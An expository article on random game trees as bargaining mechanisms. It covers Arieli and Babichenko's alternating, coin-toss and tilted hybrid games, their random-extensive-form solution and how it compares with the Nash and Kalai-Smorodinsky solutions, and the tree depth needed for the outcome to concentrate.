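Peres and colleagues also suggest a game that resembles bargaining more closely. Two people with opposite tastes in food have a map of 2ⁿ restaurants. Whoever wins each coin toss draws a straight line that divides the remaining restaurants in half, and removes those on one side. This continues until one restaurant is left. Peres and colleagues leave it to the reader to extend their proofs to this game, in which the expected payoff is again an average over all the restaurants.

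These results also depend on how the players view risk when the coins come during play. Suppose one branch gives Player 1 a share of 0.4 or 0.6, and the other gives 0.1 or 0.9. Two risk-neutral players are indifferent between the branches, but two risk-averse players would both choose the first. Their interests are then not completely opposed, and the leaves are no longer equally likely. When the players see the coins before play, their attitudes to risk don't matter, because they know which share each branch leads to.

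### A small tilt that changes sides

The outcome of the alternating game concentrates at an unequal split, while the coin-toss game is symmetric between the players but its outcome doesn't concentrate. Making the coins slightly unfair seems a natural compromise, though the result depends on which player they favour.

Suppose Player 1 controls every node with probability ½ + ε. The chance that the value is at most x then changes from p to

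(½ + ε)p² + (½ − ε)(2p − p²) = p − 2εp(1 − p).

The chance falls at every level unless it is already 0 or 1, so in a deep tree Player 1 gets almost the whole pie. Arieli and Babichenko don't discuss this case, but the result follows from the same kind of recursion. With ε = 0.05, she gets more than 0.9 of the pie with probability above 0.999 at depth 100. Peres and colleagues report a similar effect in the board game Hex when a coin toss decides who moves each turn. Any fixed edge in the toss lets a player win almost every game on a large enough board.

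In the hybrid game, Player 1 controls each node on the lowest level with probability ½ + ε, Player 2 controls each node on the next level with that probability, and the advantage keeps alternating up the tree. The hybrid game is the alternating game when the tilt ε is ½ and the coin-toss game when ε is 0.

A level that favours Player 1 changes p to q = p − 2εp(1 − p), as before. The next level favours Player 2, so the sign is reversed and q becomes q + 2εq(1 − q). The total change over both levels is

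2ε[q(1 − q) − p(1 − p)] = −2ε(p − q)(1 − p − q).

If p is strictly between 0 and 1, then q is smaller than p, so the change is zero only when q = 1 − p. Substituting the formula for q gives

2εp² + (2 − 2ε)p − 1 = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is

p = (√(1 + ε²) − 1 + ε)/(2ε).

We call this number b(ε). The sum p + q rises with p, so it is below 1 when p < b(ε) and above 1 when p > b(ε). The total change is therefore negative in the first case and positive in the second, as in the alternating game. Repeating the two levels drives every probability below b(ε) to 0 and every probability above it to 1, so with uniform leaves, the value concentrates at b(ε).

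| Tilt ε | Favoured player's chance of controlling a node | Point at which the value concentrates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.618 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.562 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.512 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.502 |

Player 1 keeps a small advantage because the lowest level favours her. For a small tilt ε, her advantage over an equal split is about ε/4, so a designer who accepts an error of 0.01 can use a tilt of up to about 0.04.

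When the tilt is small, however, the tree must be deep for the value to be predictable. With a tilt of 0.05 and only ten levels, the probability that the value is within 0.05 of 0.512 is about 0.10, hardly more than in the coin-toss game.

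## Random game trees when both players can gain

When two players divide a pie, every leaf is efficient, and the game tree only determines how they split it. Most bargainers can also end up with outcomes that are bad for both, such as a strike. To cover this case, Arieli and Babichenko let the bargaining set C have an interior, as a triangle or a disc does, and draw each leaf's payoff pair uniformly from C. Almost every leaf then lies below the efficient frontier. The players cannot propose a better agreement and can only choose between left and right, each in their own interest.

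Most other work on random game trees, including that of Angel and colleagues, assumes that the players have opposed interests. Bahmani, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *The Complexity of Games with Randomised Control*. They study win-or-lose games on graphs, and in one version they also toss a coin for every node before play. An undated PhD proposal, *Perfect information games on random trees*, lists going beyond zero-sum games as one of its aims.

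### Why selfish choices reduce waste

The simplest example is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where two risk-neutral players divide a pie of size 1 but may waste some of it. The efficient frontier is the edge where u₁ + u₂ = 1, and each player's payoff at a leaf averages 1/3.

In a zero-sum game, the players disagree at every node about which branch is better. But if we draw two leaves from the triangle, one of them is better for both players with probability 1/3, in which case it doesn't matter who chooses between them.

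Selfish choices also reduce waste on average. If Player 1 takes whichever of two random leaves is better for her, her average payoff rises from 0.333 to 0.467, while Player 2's falls only from 0.333 to 0.267. Their total rises from 0.667 to 0.733. (The figures for the triangle in this section come from direct calculation, not from a published source.)

These games are harder to analyse than zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, one probability is enough to follow the outcome through the tree, because Player 2 always takes the branch that is worse for Player 1. Here he chooses by his own payoffs, which are only loosely related to hers. Arieli and Babichenko therefore use the zero-sum recursion as a worst case, since Player 2 can't hurt Player 1 more than he would if that were his only aim.

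### The alternating game

Arieli and Babichenko prove that the outcome of the alternating game concentrates at an efficient point. Let b be the number 0.618 from the zero-sum game, and let x be the b-quantile of Player 1's payoff in a tree of some even depth.

Player 1 chooses at the next level up and Player 2 at the level above that. If Player 2 always took the branch that was worse for Player 1, these two levels would leave the probability at b, as in the zero-sum game. But he sometimes takes the branch she prefers, so the probability is b or less. Her b-quantile therefore never falls when the tree grows by two levels. The same argument works for Player 2 if we start from odd depths, where he is the next to choose. Payoffs in C are bounded, so Player 1's quantile approaches a limit x* and Player 2's approaches a limit y*.

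In a deep tree, each player almost certainly gets a payoff close to this limit or above it. For any payoff x below x*, Player 1's quantile passes x at some even depth, so the probability of her getting at most x is then below b. From there, the worst case is the zero-sum recursion, which drives every probability below b to 0. The same holds for Player 2 and any payoff below y*.

It remains to show that (x*, y*) is efficient. Suppose it isn't. Then C contains a region D of positive area in which Player 1 gets more than x* and Player 2 gets more than y*. Let m be the probability that the outcome of a tree of some even depth lies in D.

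At the next level, Player 1 chooses between two independent branches. Her quantile has not passed x*, so each branch gives her at most x* with probability at least b. Either branch may be the one in D, so the chance that one lies in D while the other gives her at most x* is at least 2bm. In that case, she takes the branch in D. At the level above, the same argument applies to Player 2 and his payoffs.

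The probability of D therefore grows by a factor of at least 2b, or about 1.236, at every level. Even if D contained only a millionth of C, its probability would exceed 1 within 66 levels. This is impossible, so no such region exists, and (x*, y*) must be efficient. Any outcome that gives both players at least nearly as much as an efficient point does must lie close to that point, so the game's outcomes concentrate there.

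The proof doesn't give a formula for the concentration point, but the rising quantiles give bounds on it. In the triangle, a random leaf gives Player 1 at most x with probability 1 − (1 − x)², so her b-quantile starts at 0.382. Player 2's b-quantile is 0.297 after Player 1 has chosen once. Neither quantile can fall below these values, and the limiting payoffs add up to 1, so Player 1's limiting share of the pie is between 0.382 and 0.703.

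Arieli and Babichenko use the zero-sum game to show that the alternating game isn't symmetric. The quantile argument extends this to some sets with an interior. Suppose the players can waste at most 2 percent of the pie, so that C is a narrow band along the line u₁ + u₂ = 1. Player 1's quantile then starts at about 0.61, and she must get at least that much in the game, although C is symmetric.

### Fair coins lead to the frontier

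In the coin-toss game, Arieli and Babichenko find that the outcome approaches the efficient frontier but doesn't settle at any one point on it. To see why it approaches the frontier, let z = (z₁, z₂) be a point in C just below the frontier. For a tree of a given depth, let a be the probability that the outcome is better than z for both players, and let l be the probability that neither player gets more than at z. Let F₁ be the probability that Player 1 gets at most z₁, and F₂ the probability that Player 2 gets at most z₂.

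If the tree is one level deeper, its outcome is better than z for both players in at least these cases:

- Both branches are better than z for both players. This has probability a².
- Player 1 controls the node, one branch is better than z for both players, and the other gives her at most z₁. This has probability ½ × 2aF₁ = aF₁.
- Player 2 controls the node, one branch is better than z for both players, and the other gives him at most z₂. This has probability aF₂.

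The total is a(a + F₁ + F₂). Outcomes that are better than z for only one player count towards either F₁ or F₂, and outcomes that are better for neither count towards both. The sum in brackets is therefore 1 + l, so a grows by at least this factor.

In the triangle with z = (0.4, 0.4), a random leaf is better than z for both players with probability 0.04 and no better for either with probability 0.32. After one level, the chance of an outcome better than z for both is therefore at least 0.04 × 1.32, or about 0.053.

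The probability a never falls, and it would eventually exceed 1 if l stayed above some positive number at infinitely many depths, so l must shrink to 0. To extend this to the whole frontier, Arieli and Babichenko choose a finite number of points just below it, close enough together that for every outcome farther than a given distance from the frontier, at least one of the points is at least as good for both players. Each point's l goes to 0, so the total probability of those outcomes does too.

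When one branch is better for both players, whoever controls the node takes it, and enough such choices remove almost all the inefficiency. Efficiency therefore does not depend on the players taking turns or on any other particular rule for who moves at each node.

### Why the outcome stays spread out

With a fair coin, the players have no common reason to prefer one end of the frontier to the other. In the zero-sum coin-toss game, the two players' choices cancel out, so adding a level doesn't change the probability that Player 1 gets more than any given payoff. In a set with an interior, Player 2 sometimes takes the branch she prefers, so adding a level can't reduce this probability. The same is true for Player 2's payoff.

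In the triangle, 4 percent of leaves give Player 1 more than 0.8, and another 4 percent give Player 2 more than 0.8. Each player therefore has at least a 4 percent chance of getting more than 0.8, however deep the tree is, so the probability that the outcome is close to any single point can't be near 1.

Arieli and Babichenko prove the lack of concentration only for zero-sum games. For sets with an interior, they state that the limiting distribution has positive density along the whole frontier. By the argument above, which they don't make, this distribution can't collapse to a point unless the set has a corner that gives both players their best possible payoff, as a square does, so that there is nothing to bargain over.

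### The median outcome

The outcome of the coin-toss game stays unpredictable as levels are added, but each player's median payoff converges. Adding a level never reduces a player's chance of getting more than a given payoff, so neither median can fall. In the triangle, each player's median rises from 0.293 for a single leaf to about 0.341 after one level.

The two medians therefore approach limits, and Arieli and Babichenko show that these limits form an efficient point. If a region of C were better for both players than this point, its probability m would become at least m(m + F₁ + F₂) from one level to the next, where F₁ and F₂ are now the chances that the players get no more than their limiting medians. Both are at least ½ because the medians approach their limits from below. So m would grow by a factor of at least 1 + m at every level and would again eventually exceed 1, which is impossible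 for a probability.

The limits can't lie beyond the frontier either. If they did, then at some finite depth no outcome would give both players at least their medians. Outcomes that give Player 1 at least her median would have half of the probability, and outcomes that give Player 2 at least his would have the other half. Outcomes that give both players less than their medians would then have probability zero, but they have positive probability at every finite depth.

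Along the frontier, more for one player means less for the other. The median point therefore splits the likely outcomes of a deep coin-toss game into halves, one better for Player 1 and the other better for Player 2. In the triangle, the median is the equal split, (½, ½). However, a designer who runs the coin-toss game will probably get an outcome other than the median.

### A tilted coin selects a point

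Arieli and Babichenko prove that in the hybrid game, where the coins favour the players at alternate levels, the outcome concentrates at an efficient point for every fixed tilt ε > 0. They also prove that if C is symmetric, this point approaches the diagonal, where the players' payoffs are equal, as ε shrinks.

The proof of the concentration result reuses the argument for the alternating game, replacing b with b(ε), the concentration point of the zero-sum hybrid game. Each player's b(ε)-quantile never decreases over two levels, because the zero-sum recursion is still the worst case. The quantiles converge, and each player almost certainly gets close to the limit of their own quantiles or more.

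The argument about a region D that is better for both players needs a small change, because the favoured player doesn't control every node. Counting as in the coin-toss game shows that the probability of D grows at each level by a factor of at least

1 + 2ε(2b(ε) − 1).

This factor comes from combining Arieli and Babichenko's arguments for the other two games, though they don't give it themselves. It equals 2b when ε is ½, as it should, and is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.1. But any factor above 1 leads to a contradiction if the tree is deep enough, so the limit is efficient for every positive tilt.

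The result about symmetric sets depends on the fact that, as the tilt shrinks to zero, the hybrid game's concentration point approaches the coin-toss game's median point. Arieli and Babichenko call this "somewhat surprising", since only the hybrid game has a predictable outcome.

To prove it, they first choose a depth at which the medians of the coin-toss game are close to their limits, then hold that depth fixed and make the tilt ε so small that the two games are nearly the same. We can build the hybrid game from the coin-toss game by tossing a fair coin for every node and then, with probability 2ε at each node, giving control to the favoured player whatever the coin showed. If no overrides happen, the games are identical. A tree of depth 10 has 1,023 nodes, so with a tilt of 0.00001 the probability of no overrides is about 98 percent.

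This comparison of the games is very cautious, because most overrides don't change the outcome. In the zero-sum case, a tilt of 0.05 made little difference at depth 10, although a tree of that size would almost certainly contain overrides. A crude comparison is still enough for a proof about limits.

When the tilt is tiny, b(ε) is also close to ½, so the hybrid game's quantiles at the chosen depth are close to the coin-toss game's medians. Adding more levels to the hybrid game can't lower its quantiles. The hybrid game's concentration point therefore gives each player at least nearly as much as the median point does. Both points are efficient, so neither player can get much more without the other getting less.

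Suppose that, in the triangle, both quantiles have reached 0.49 at the chosen depth. As the tree grows, each player ends up with at least 0.49. Since they share a pie of size 1, neither can get more than 0.51.

In any symmetric set, the coin-toss game treats the players identically, so their medians are equal at every depth and the median point is on the diagonal. The hybrid game approaches that point as the tilt shrinks.

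| Game | Concentrates at one point | Efficient in deep trees | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | Yes | Yes | No, it can favour the player who moves last |
| Coin-toss | No | Yes | Yes, but only before the draw |
| Hybrid with a fixed tilt | Yes | Yes | Nearly, if the tilt is small |

### The random-extensive-form solution

Arieli and Babichenko use the hybrid game to define a new bargaining solution. The random-extensive-form (REF) solution is the point that the hybrid game's outcome approaches as the depth goes to infinity first and the tilt then goes to zero:

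lim (ε → 0) lim (n → ∞) of the outcome of the hybrid game with depth n and tilt ε.

Because of the link between the two games, the solution is also the limit of the players' median payoffs in the coin-toss game. This description doesn't involve the tilt, and Arieli and Babichenko regard the coin-toss game as the more natural of the two. But the description only identifies the solution, and the designer needs the tilt to make the players end up near it.

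In the abstract of the journal version, *Random extensive form games* (2016), Arieli and Babichenko no longer mention bargaining. They describe their analysis as a way to implement a Pareto efficient outcome, which is a weaker claim than proposing a new solution to the bargaining problem.

### Depth first, then tilt

The order of the two limits in the definition matters. If the tilt goes to zero first, at a fixed depth, the hybrid game becomes the coin-toss game. Making the tree deeper after that brings the outcome closer to the frontier, but the outcome remains spread along the frontier.

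Changing the depth and the tilt together can fail in the same way. Suppose the designer uses a tilt of 4⁻ⁿ at depth n. The tree has fewer than 2ⁿ nodes, each with an override probability of 2 × 4⁻ⁿ, so the chance of at least one override is below 2¹⁻ⁿ. At depth 10 this is about 0.002. As the tree grows, the game becomes harder to distinguish from the coin-toss game, and its outcome never concentrates.

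At any one level, the tilt only slightly affects who chooses, but over enough levels it pushes the outcome towards a single point. A smaller tilt moves that point closer to the REF solution but also weakens the push, so the tree has to be deeper.

The designer therefore has to make her choices in a fixed order. Suppose she wants the outcome to lie within δ of the REF solution with probability at least 1 − η.

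1. She chooses a tilt ε small enough that the hybrid game's concentration point lies within δ/2 of the REF solution.
2. Keeping this tilt, she chooses a depth n large enough that the outcome lies within δ/2 of the concentration point with probability at least 1 − η.
3. She draws the payoffs and tosses the coins, and the players see the finished tree and play.

The two errors add up to at most δ, so this meets the high-probability standard of implementation. If her tilt is too large, the outcome will reliably be in the wrong place, and if it is too small for her chosen depth, the outcome may be almost anywhere along the frontier.

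Arieli and Babichenko's theorem guarantees that a suitable tilt and depth exist for each C, but it does not specify them. The formula for b(ε) determines the first step for the zero-sum pie, but Arieli and Babichenko have no such formula for sets with an interior.

### What the proofs require

Arieli and Babichenko assume for simplicity that C is convex and that the leaf law is uniform, but they also list the properties their proofs use. C must be compact (bounded and containing its boundary) and must have an interior. For every inefficient point in C, the set of points that are at least as good for both players must also have an interior. Otherwise, the region D in the proofs might contain no leaves.

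A square is convex but doesn't quite meet this last requirement. If each player's payoff can be anything from 0 to 1, the point (1, 0.5) is inefficient, but the points that improve on it form only a line segment. The alternating game still works, and its outcome approaches (1, 1), because the two payoffs at each leaf are independent, so each player's choices raise their own payoff without affecting the distribution of the other's.

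The hybrid game also requires the frontier to be a connected path with the Lipschitz property, which means that for some fixed number λ, one player's gain from moving along the frontier is never more than λ times the other's loss. Without this condition, the last step of the proof could fail. On an almost flat stretch of the frontier, a point could be nearly as good as the median point for Player 2 and much better for Player 1, so knowing that both players get nearly their median payoff or more wouldn't show that the outcome is near the median point.

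Arieli and Babichenko add that the condition only has to hold near the median point. This helps with the earlier pie, where Player 2 values a share s at √s. If the players can also waste some of the pie, C is the area under the curve u₂ = √(1 − u₁). No single λ works for the whole curve, because it becomes vertical where Player 1 gets everything. But Player 2's median starts above zero and never falls, so the median point can't be there, and the condition holds near the median point.

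C doesn't have to be convex. Its frontier may curve inwards as long as it meets the other conditions. Such a frontier can arise when the players have no way to agree on a lottery.

The leaf law also needn't be uniform, but it must have no atoms (no single payoff pair has positive probability) and positive density everywhere in C, so that every region of C, however small, supplies some of the leaves. The theorems hold for any such law, although different laws can lead to different efficient points.

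## Which agreement the random game selects

When the leaf law is uniform, the REF solution picks one point from every bargaining set. Arieli and Babichenko prove that it is a standard solution, meaning that it satisfies Pareto efficiency, symmetry and invariance to rescaling. Efficiency and symmetry follow from its link with the coin-toss game's median outcome, which is efficient and gives the players equal payoffs when the set is symmetric.

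Invariance to rescaling holds because a uniform distribution stays uniform when the units change. Doubling all of Player 1's payoffs doubles the area of every region of C, so a region that made up a tenth of C still does. A uniform draw from the new set is therefore equivalent to a draw from the old set with Player 1's payoff doubled. Moving the zero of a payoff scale doesn't change areas. Neither change affects how a player ranks two leaves, and the coins don't depend on payoffs, so backward induction leads to the same leaf at every depth and tilt. The REF solution changes only in its units.

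These axioms alone determine the solution on some sets, such as the triangle with corners (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, b). Dividing Player 1's payoffs by a and Player 2's by b makes the triangle symmetric, so its solution is (½, ½) after rescaling, or (a/2, b/2) in the original units. With disagreement at (0, 0), the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give the same point because both satisfy these axioms.

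### At least the median

Even when no rescaling makes the set C symmetric, the REF solution gives each player at least the median payoff of a uniform draw from C. This is because each player's median in the coin-toss game starts at the median of a single leaf and never falls, and the REF solution is the limit of these medians.

In the set with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0.8) and (0, 1), the total area is 1.3. The part that gives Player 1 at most x has area x − 0.1x² when x is no more than 1, and this reaches half of the total at about x = 0.70. The part that gives Player 2 at most y has area 2y − 0.625y² when y is no more than 0.8, and this reaches half at about y = 0.37. The REF solution therefore lies on the frontier between (0.70, 0.86) and (1.54, 0.37). Adding one level to the tree raises the medians to about 0.82 and 0.44, which narrows the range. (The figures for this set come from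 direct calculation, not from a published source.)

| Solution, with disagreement at (0, 0) where it matters | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Area monotonic | 1.19 | 0.65 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1.23 | 0.62 |
| REF, from the medians after one level | 0.82 to 1.45 | 0.44 to 0.84 |

The bound is too loose to show which other solution is closest to the REF solution, but it holds in every set. If the payoffs in C start at zero and players can always waste some of what they get, the triangle is the worst case, so each player gets at least 29 percent of their best payoff.

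The area monotonic solution is also related, although Arieli and Babichenko don't discuss it. In this set, each player has a probability of 0.20 of getting more from a random leaf than from the area monotonic point. The players' chances of getting more than they do at the REF point are also equal, but for the outcome of a very deep coin-toss game, where both are close to one half.

For each tree depth, we can look for the frontier point that equalises the two chances. This point starts at the area monotonic solution and approaches the REF solution as the tree grows. Adding one level moves it only from (1.188, 0.650) to (1.183, 0.654), which suggests that the two solutions may be close here, though many small moves could add up.

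### No formula and no full set of axioms

Arieli and Babichenko give no closed formula for the REF solution and no list of axioms that only this solution satisfies. Finding the solution in a given set requires following the distribution of outcomes level by level.

Later work does not seem to have filled this gap. Most papers that cite Arieli and Babichenko are about random games, the evaluation of game trees or learning in games. Larsson and Babichenko went on to study win-or-lose trees and did not return to bargaining. Thomson's *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, a survey of about ten years of research, does not cite Arieli and Babichenko.

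The area monotonic solution has a formula and can also be characterised by axioms. Anbarci and Bigelow replaced Nash's contraction independence with an axiom called area monotonicity, and showed that only this solution satisfies it together with symmetry, a weak form of efficiency and invariance to rescaling.

The more recent *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) uses five axioms to single out a solution that first gives each of two players half of their best payoff and then divides the rest equally. In the set above, this solution starts from (1, 0.5) and ends at about (1.17, 0.67). One of the axioms, midpoint domination, requires that each player get at least half of their best payoff. The medians calculated so far guarantee less, and it is unclear whether the REF solution always meets the axiom.

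Peitler (2023) argues that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can represent the choices of a single rational decision-maker under the usual axioms for choice between lotteries. He derives the relative utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of normalised utilities, from the requirement that randomising should never make the players strictly better or worse off, along with other standard axioms. He then gives a game that implements this solution in subgame perfect equilibrium.

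A proof in *Rational Bargaining* (2026) shows a difficulty with implementing this solution exactly. When two risk-neutral players divide a pie, every division has the same total, so the solution contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose some game has a subgame perfect equilibrium for each of these outcomes. In the first equilibrium, Player 1's strategy holds Player 2 to 0 whatever Player 2 does, and in the second, Player 2's strategy does the same to Player 1. If each player uses the strategy from the equilibrium they prefer, both get 0 and neither can gain by switching. Adjusting their plans after unexpected moves makes this a subgame perfect equilibrium too, so any such game has an equilibrium that wastes the whole pie. The hybrid game avoids this problem because its target is a single point and each tree has only one equilibrium outcome.

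### Bargaining without a disagreement point

Arieli and Babichenko define a bargaining problem by C alone, so the REF solution does not depend on what the players could get without a deal. If Player 1 could secure a payoff of 1 on her own in the set above, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would move to (1.5, 0.4), but the REF solution would not change. The median bound doesn't rule out a REF solution that gives her less than 1, in which case she would refuse to play.

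The designer can fix this by drawing leaves only from agreements that leave neither player worse off than disagreement. In the example, the remaining set is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.8), and the three axioms then put the REF solution at (1.5, 0.4), the same point as the other two. If players can always waste payoffs, the disagreement point is the bottom-left corner of the remaining set, so the set still determines it. But the designer now has to know what each player would get without a deal.

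The repair works because the REF solution violates contraction independence. When two risk-neutral players divide a pie and may waste part of it, the REF solution is (½, ½). Removing every agreement that gives Player 1 less than 0.2 leaves a smaller triangle with corners (0.2, 0), (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8), whose REF solution is (0.6, 0.4). The solution changes even though the equal split is still available. This argument uses only the three standard axioms, so no standard solution that depends on C alone can satisfy contraction independence. Nash's solution can satisfy it because his disagreement point stays fixed while the set shrinks.

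The problem is more general. In *Reference functions and possibility theorems for cardinal social choice problems*, Conley, Wilkie and McLean (1996) adapted three well-known systems of bargaining axioms (Nash's, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and a later one by Kalai) to problems that consist of a set alone, and found that none of the adapted systems could be satisfied. They then added a rule that picks a reference point from every set, and required some of the axioms only for sets with the same reference point. This made solutions like those of ordinary bargaining theory possible again.

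Some bargaining problems, however, have no clear disagreement point. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, gives the example of two roommates in the only available flat in town, who have to agree on cleaning, cooking and music. If they fail, they still have to live together and will settle into some pattern of behaviour, but the description of the problem does not determine which one, so a designer would have to guess the disagreement point.

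Vartiainen lets the solution choose two points, an agreement s and a reference point r that is worse for both players, so as to maximise

(s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂).

He proves that only this rule satisfies versions of Nash's axioms adapted to pairs of points. His version of contraction independence applies only if both points remain in the smaller set. In the pie example, removing the agreements below 0.2 also removes the reference point (0, 0), so the agreement may change. *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters, 2011) similarly extends the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and gives two sets of axioms for it, each on a restricted class of problems.

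In the set with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0.8) and (0, 1), both extended solutions use (0, 0) as the reference point and so give the ordinary Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky answers. Leaving out the disagreement point is therefore not unusual in itself, and it suits problems like the roommates'. But the reference point is explicit in both extended solutions and is supported by axioms.

### The choice of leaf law

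The selected agreement also depends on how the designer draws the leaves. In the zero-sum coin-toss game, at every depth, the outcome has the same distribution as a single leaf, so the limit of the hybrid game as the tilt shrinks is the median of that distribution. If the leaves are uniform shares of a pie, Player 1 gets one half. If the designer squares each uniform draw, Player 1 gets a quarter. Every division of the pie is the median of some leaf distribution, so the fairness of the result depends on which distribution the designer chooses.

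The same is true of sets with an interior. Suppose the designer draws 40 percent of the leaves uniformly from the set in the table, and the other 60 percent from a copy of it shrunk to a hundredth of its width and height around the Kalai-Smorodinsky point. Every leaf from the smaller copy gives Player 1 at least 1.218 and Player 2 at least 0.609. These are more than half of the leaves, so both medians start at least this high and never fall. The limit of the hybrid game must then give Player 1 between 1.218 and 1.239, close to the Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff of 1.231.

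The same method works for the Nash solution or any other standard solution, and the resulting rule still comes close to satisfying all three axioms. Arieli and Babichenko don't make this argument, but it follows from their result about medians. A designer who does this has to calculate the target first, so her game is open to the objection that Bergin and Duggan raised against games that theorists tailor to a known problem.

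The argument for the uniform law is that it doesn't build in a target. Arieli and Babichenko also interpret it as a way of counting games. If we list the payoffs at all the leaves as one long vector, a uniform draw gives every set of vectors a probability proportional to its volume. They can then say that almost all large games of this type have an outcome near the concentration point, which could therefore serve as a benchmark even if nobody designs the game.

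This interpretation depends on how one measures volume. In a deep tree with uniform shares of a pie, about half of the leaves give Player 1 more than half the pie. If the designer squares the shares, only about 29 percent do. With thousands of leaves, a tree that is typical under one distribution is extremely unusual under the other. "Almost all" also covers only trees in which the designer assigns the nodes by tossing the right coins, since other ways of assigning them lead to other outcomes.

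Games of offers can have the same weakness, since Anbarci's finite schemes of offers and vetoes also rely on an even spread of payoffs. But a negotiator in those schemes can examine a list of actual proposals, whereas in a random tree the designer alone chooses the distribution from which the leaves are drawn.

### What the designer must know

To draw payoffs uniformly from C, the designer has to know the players' utilities up to a choice of units. She can't avoid this requirement, because the REF solution depends on the players' attitudes to risk. Suppose again that the players divide a pie and may waste some of it. If both are risk-neutral, the REF solution is an equal split. If Player 2 instead values a share s at s^0.1, which makes him extremely risk-averse, direct calculation gives Player 1 a median payoff of about 0.57 after a single level, so the REF solution gives her at least 57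 percent of the pie. The Nash solution would give her 91 percent and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution about 84 percent.

A designer who doesn't know the players' utilities could instead draw physical outcomes from a fixed probability distribution, so that each leaf specifies how much pie each player receives and how much is wasted. Only the players' rankings of the leaves would then matter. If both prefer more pie to less and the distribution treats them alike, the outcome approaches an equal split whatever their attitudes to risk.

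This version no longer produces a bargaining solution in Nash's sense, because the outcome depends on the physical agreements and not only on their payoffs. Thomson notes in his survey that no two-player solution in Nash's sense can depend only on the players' rankings and always make both better off than disagreement, so any rule that does both must also depend on the physical agreements.

To see why, suppose two players divide a pie without waste, and we replace Player 1's payoff u₁ with u₁² and Player 2's payoff u₂ with 1 − (1 − u₂)². Neither player's ranking of the divisions changes. The payoffs (x, 1 − x) become (x², 1 − x²), so the frontier stays the same, but every point on it moves except (0, 1) and (1, 0). A rule that depends only on the set of payoffs and the players' rankings would have to pick one of those two points, where one player gets nothing.

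Drawing physical outcomes is more useful when the designer doesn't know how the players rank them. Suppose she knows which household rules are possible but not how the roommates feel about them, and she fills the leaves with randomly drawn rules. If the resulting payoffs meet Arieli and Babichenko's conditions, a deep tree with a small tilt will probably lead to a nearly efficient rule. By the median argument, each roommate will also like this rule at least about as much as the median rule she might have drawn. However, she can't be sure that her tree is deep enough, because the required depth depends on the roommates' preferences.

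### From a new solution to an efficient outcome

In their 2015 abstract, Arieli and Babichenko wrote that they had derived "a novel solution concept" for bargaining problems from games with uniformly drawn payoffs. Babichenko used the same phrase that October in the seminar abstract *Random Extensive Form Game and its Application to Bargaining* (2015). In the journal version of November 2016, Arieli and Babichenko replaced it with the weaker claim about implementing an efficient outcome and no longer described the draws as uniform.

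The later claim avoids most of the objections above. It doesn't require a disagreement point or a unique set of axioms, and it holds even though different leaf laws lead to different efficient points. The alternating game already concentrates at an efficient point without any coins, so the small tilt is needed only for symmetry.

Efficiency alone, though, is easy to achieve. A designer who knows nothing about the players' preferences could let Player 1 choose any agreement. If she has a single favourite, the result is efficient, but Player 2 may get nothing. A random tree protects both players. Even in the alternating game, the last mover very likely gets at least about the 0.618-quantile of her payoff from a single random leaf, and the other player at least about the 0.382-quantile of his.

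## How large the game must be and what players must compute

When two players divide a pie without waste, the recursions for the zero-sum games show how deep the tree must be for the outcome to be close to its target.

### How fast the value settles

In the alternating game, adding two levels changes a probability p to φ(p) = 2p² − p⁴, which leaves 0.618 unchanged. The slope of φ there is 1.528, so a probability that starts 0.001 above 0.618 is about 0.0015 above it after two levels and 0.0023 above it after four. Adding more levels increases any small difference from 0.618 until the probability is close to 0 or 1.

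Ali Khan and colleagues turn this observation into a limit law. Let V be the value of a tree of depth 2k with uniform leaves. As k grows, the distribution of

1.528ᵏ × (V − 0.618)

approaches a fixed continuous distribution. In a deep tree, the distribution of the value therefore keeps the same shape from one depth to the next, while its width shrinks by a factor of 1.528 every two levels. (In their trees the minimising player moves last, so their concentration point is 0.382, but the factor is the same.) For other continuous leaf laws, the same result holds once each payoff is replaced by its quantile.

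At depth 10, the value lies between 0.5 and 0.7 with probability 0.97. At depth 22, the spread is 12.7 times smaller, so the value lies between about 0.609 and 0.624 with roughly the same probability.

A tenfold narrowing takes about 11 more levels, which multiplies the number of leaves by nearly 2,000. Averaging many independent leaves gives a tenfold gain in precision with only 100 times as many leaves. The alternating game uses its leaves less efficiently, but its trees are still small enough for a computer.

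### The price of near-symmetry

The same calculation works for the hybrid game. A level that favours Player 1 changes p to p − 2εp(1 − p), which takes the concentration point b to 1 − b. The slope at b is 1 + 2ε(2b − 1), and the next level has the same slope at 1 − b. Since 2b − 1 = 2εb(1 − b), two levels together shrink the spread by a factor of

(1 + 4ε²b(1 − b))².

With a tilt of ½, this is again 1.528. The factor and the sizes below were calculated directly with Arieli and Babichenko's recursion and are not given in their paper.

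| Tilt ε | Concentration point | Factor per two levels | Levels for a tenfold narrowing | Leaves in a tree of that depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.618 | 1.528 | 11 | 2,048 |
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 1.127 | 39 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.020 | 232 | 7 × 10⁶⁹ |
| 0.05 | 0.512 | 1.005 | 923 | 7 × 10²⁷⁷ |

Two people could play a game of 232 moves in an afternoon, but its tree has about 10⁷⁰ leaves, too many to write down. For a small tilt, a tenfold narrowing takes about 2.3/ε² levels, and Player 1's advantage is proportional to ε. Halving the advantage therefore quadruples the number of levels and raises the number of leaves to the fourth power.

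Suppose the designer wants Player 1's share to be within 0.05 of one half with probability 0.95. A larger tilt narrows the distribution faster but moves its centre towards the edge of the permitted range. The best compromise is a tilt of about 0.185, which puts the centre at 0.546 and requires about 160 levels, or 10⁴⁸ leaves. To get the share within 0.01 of one half, she needs about 5,300 levels.

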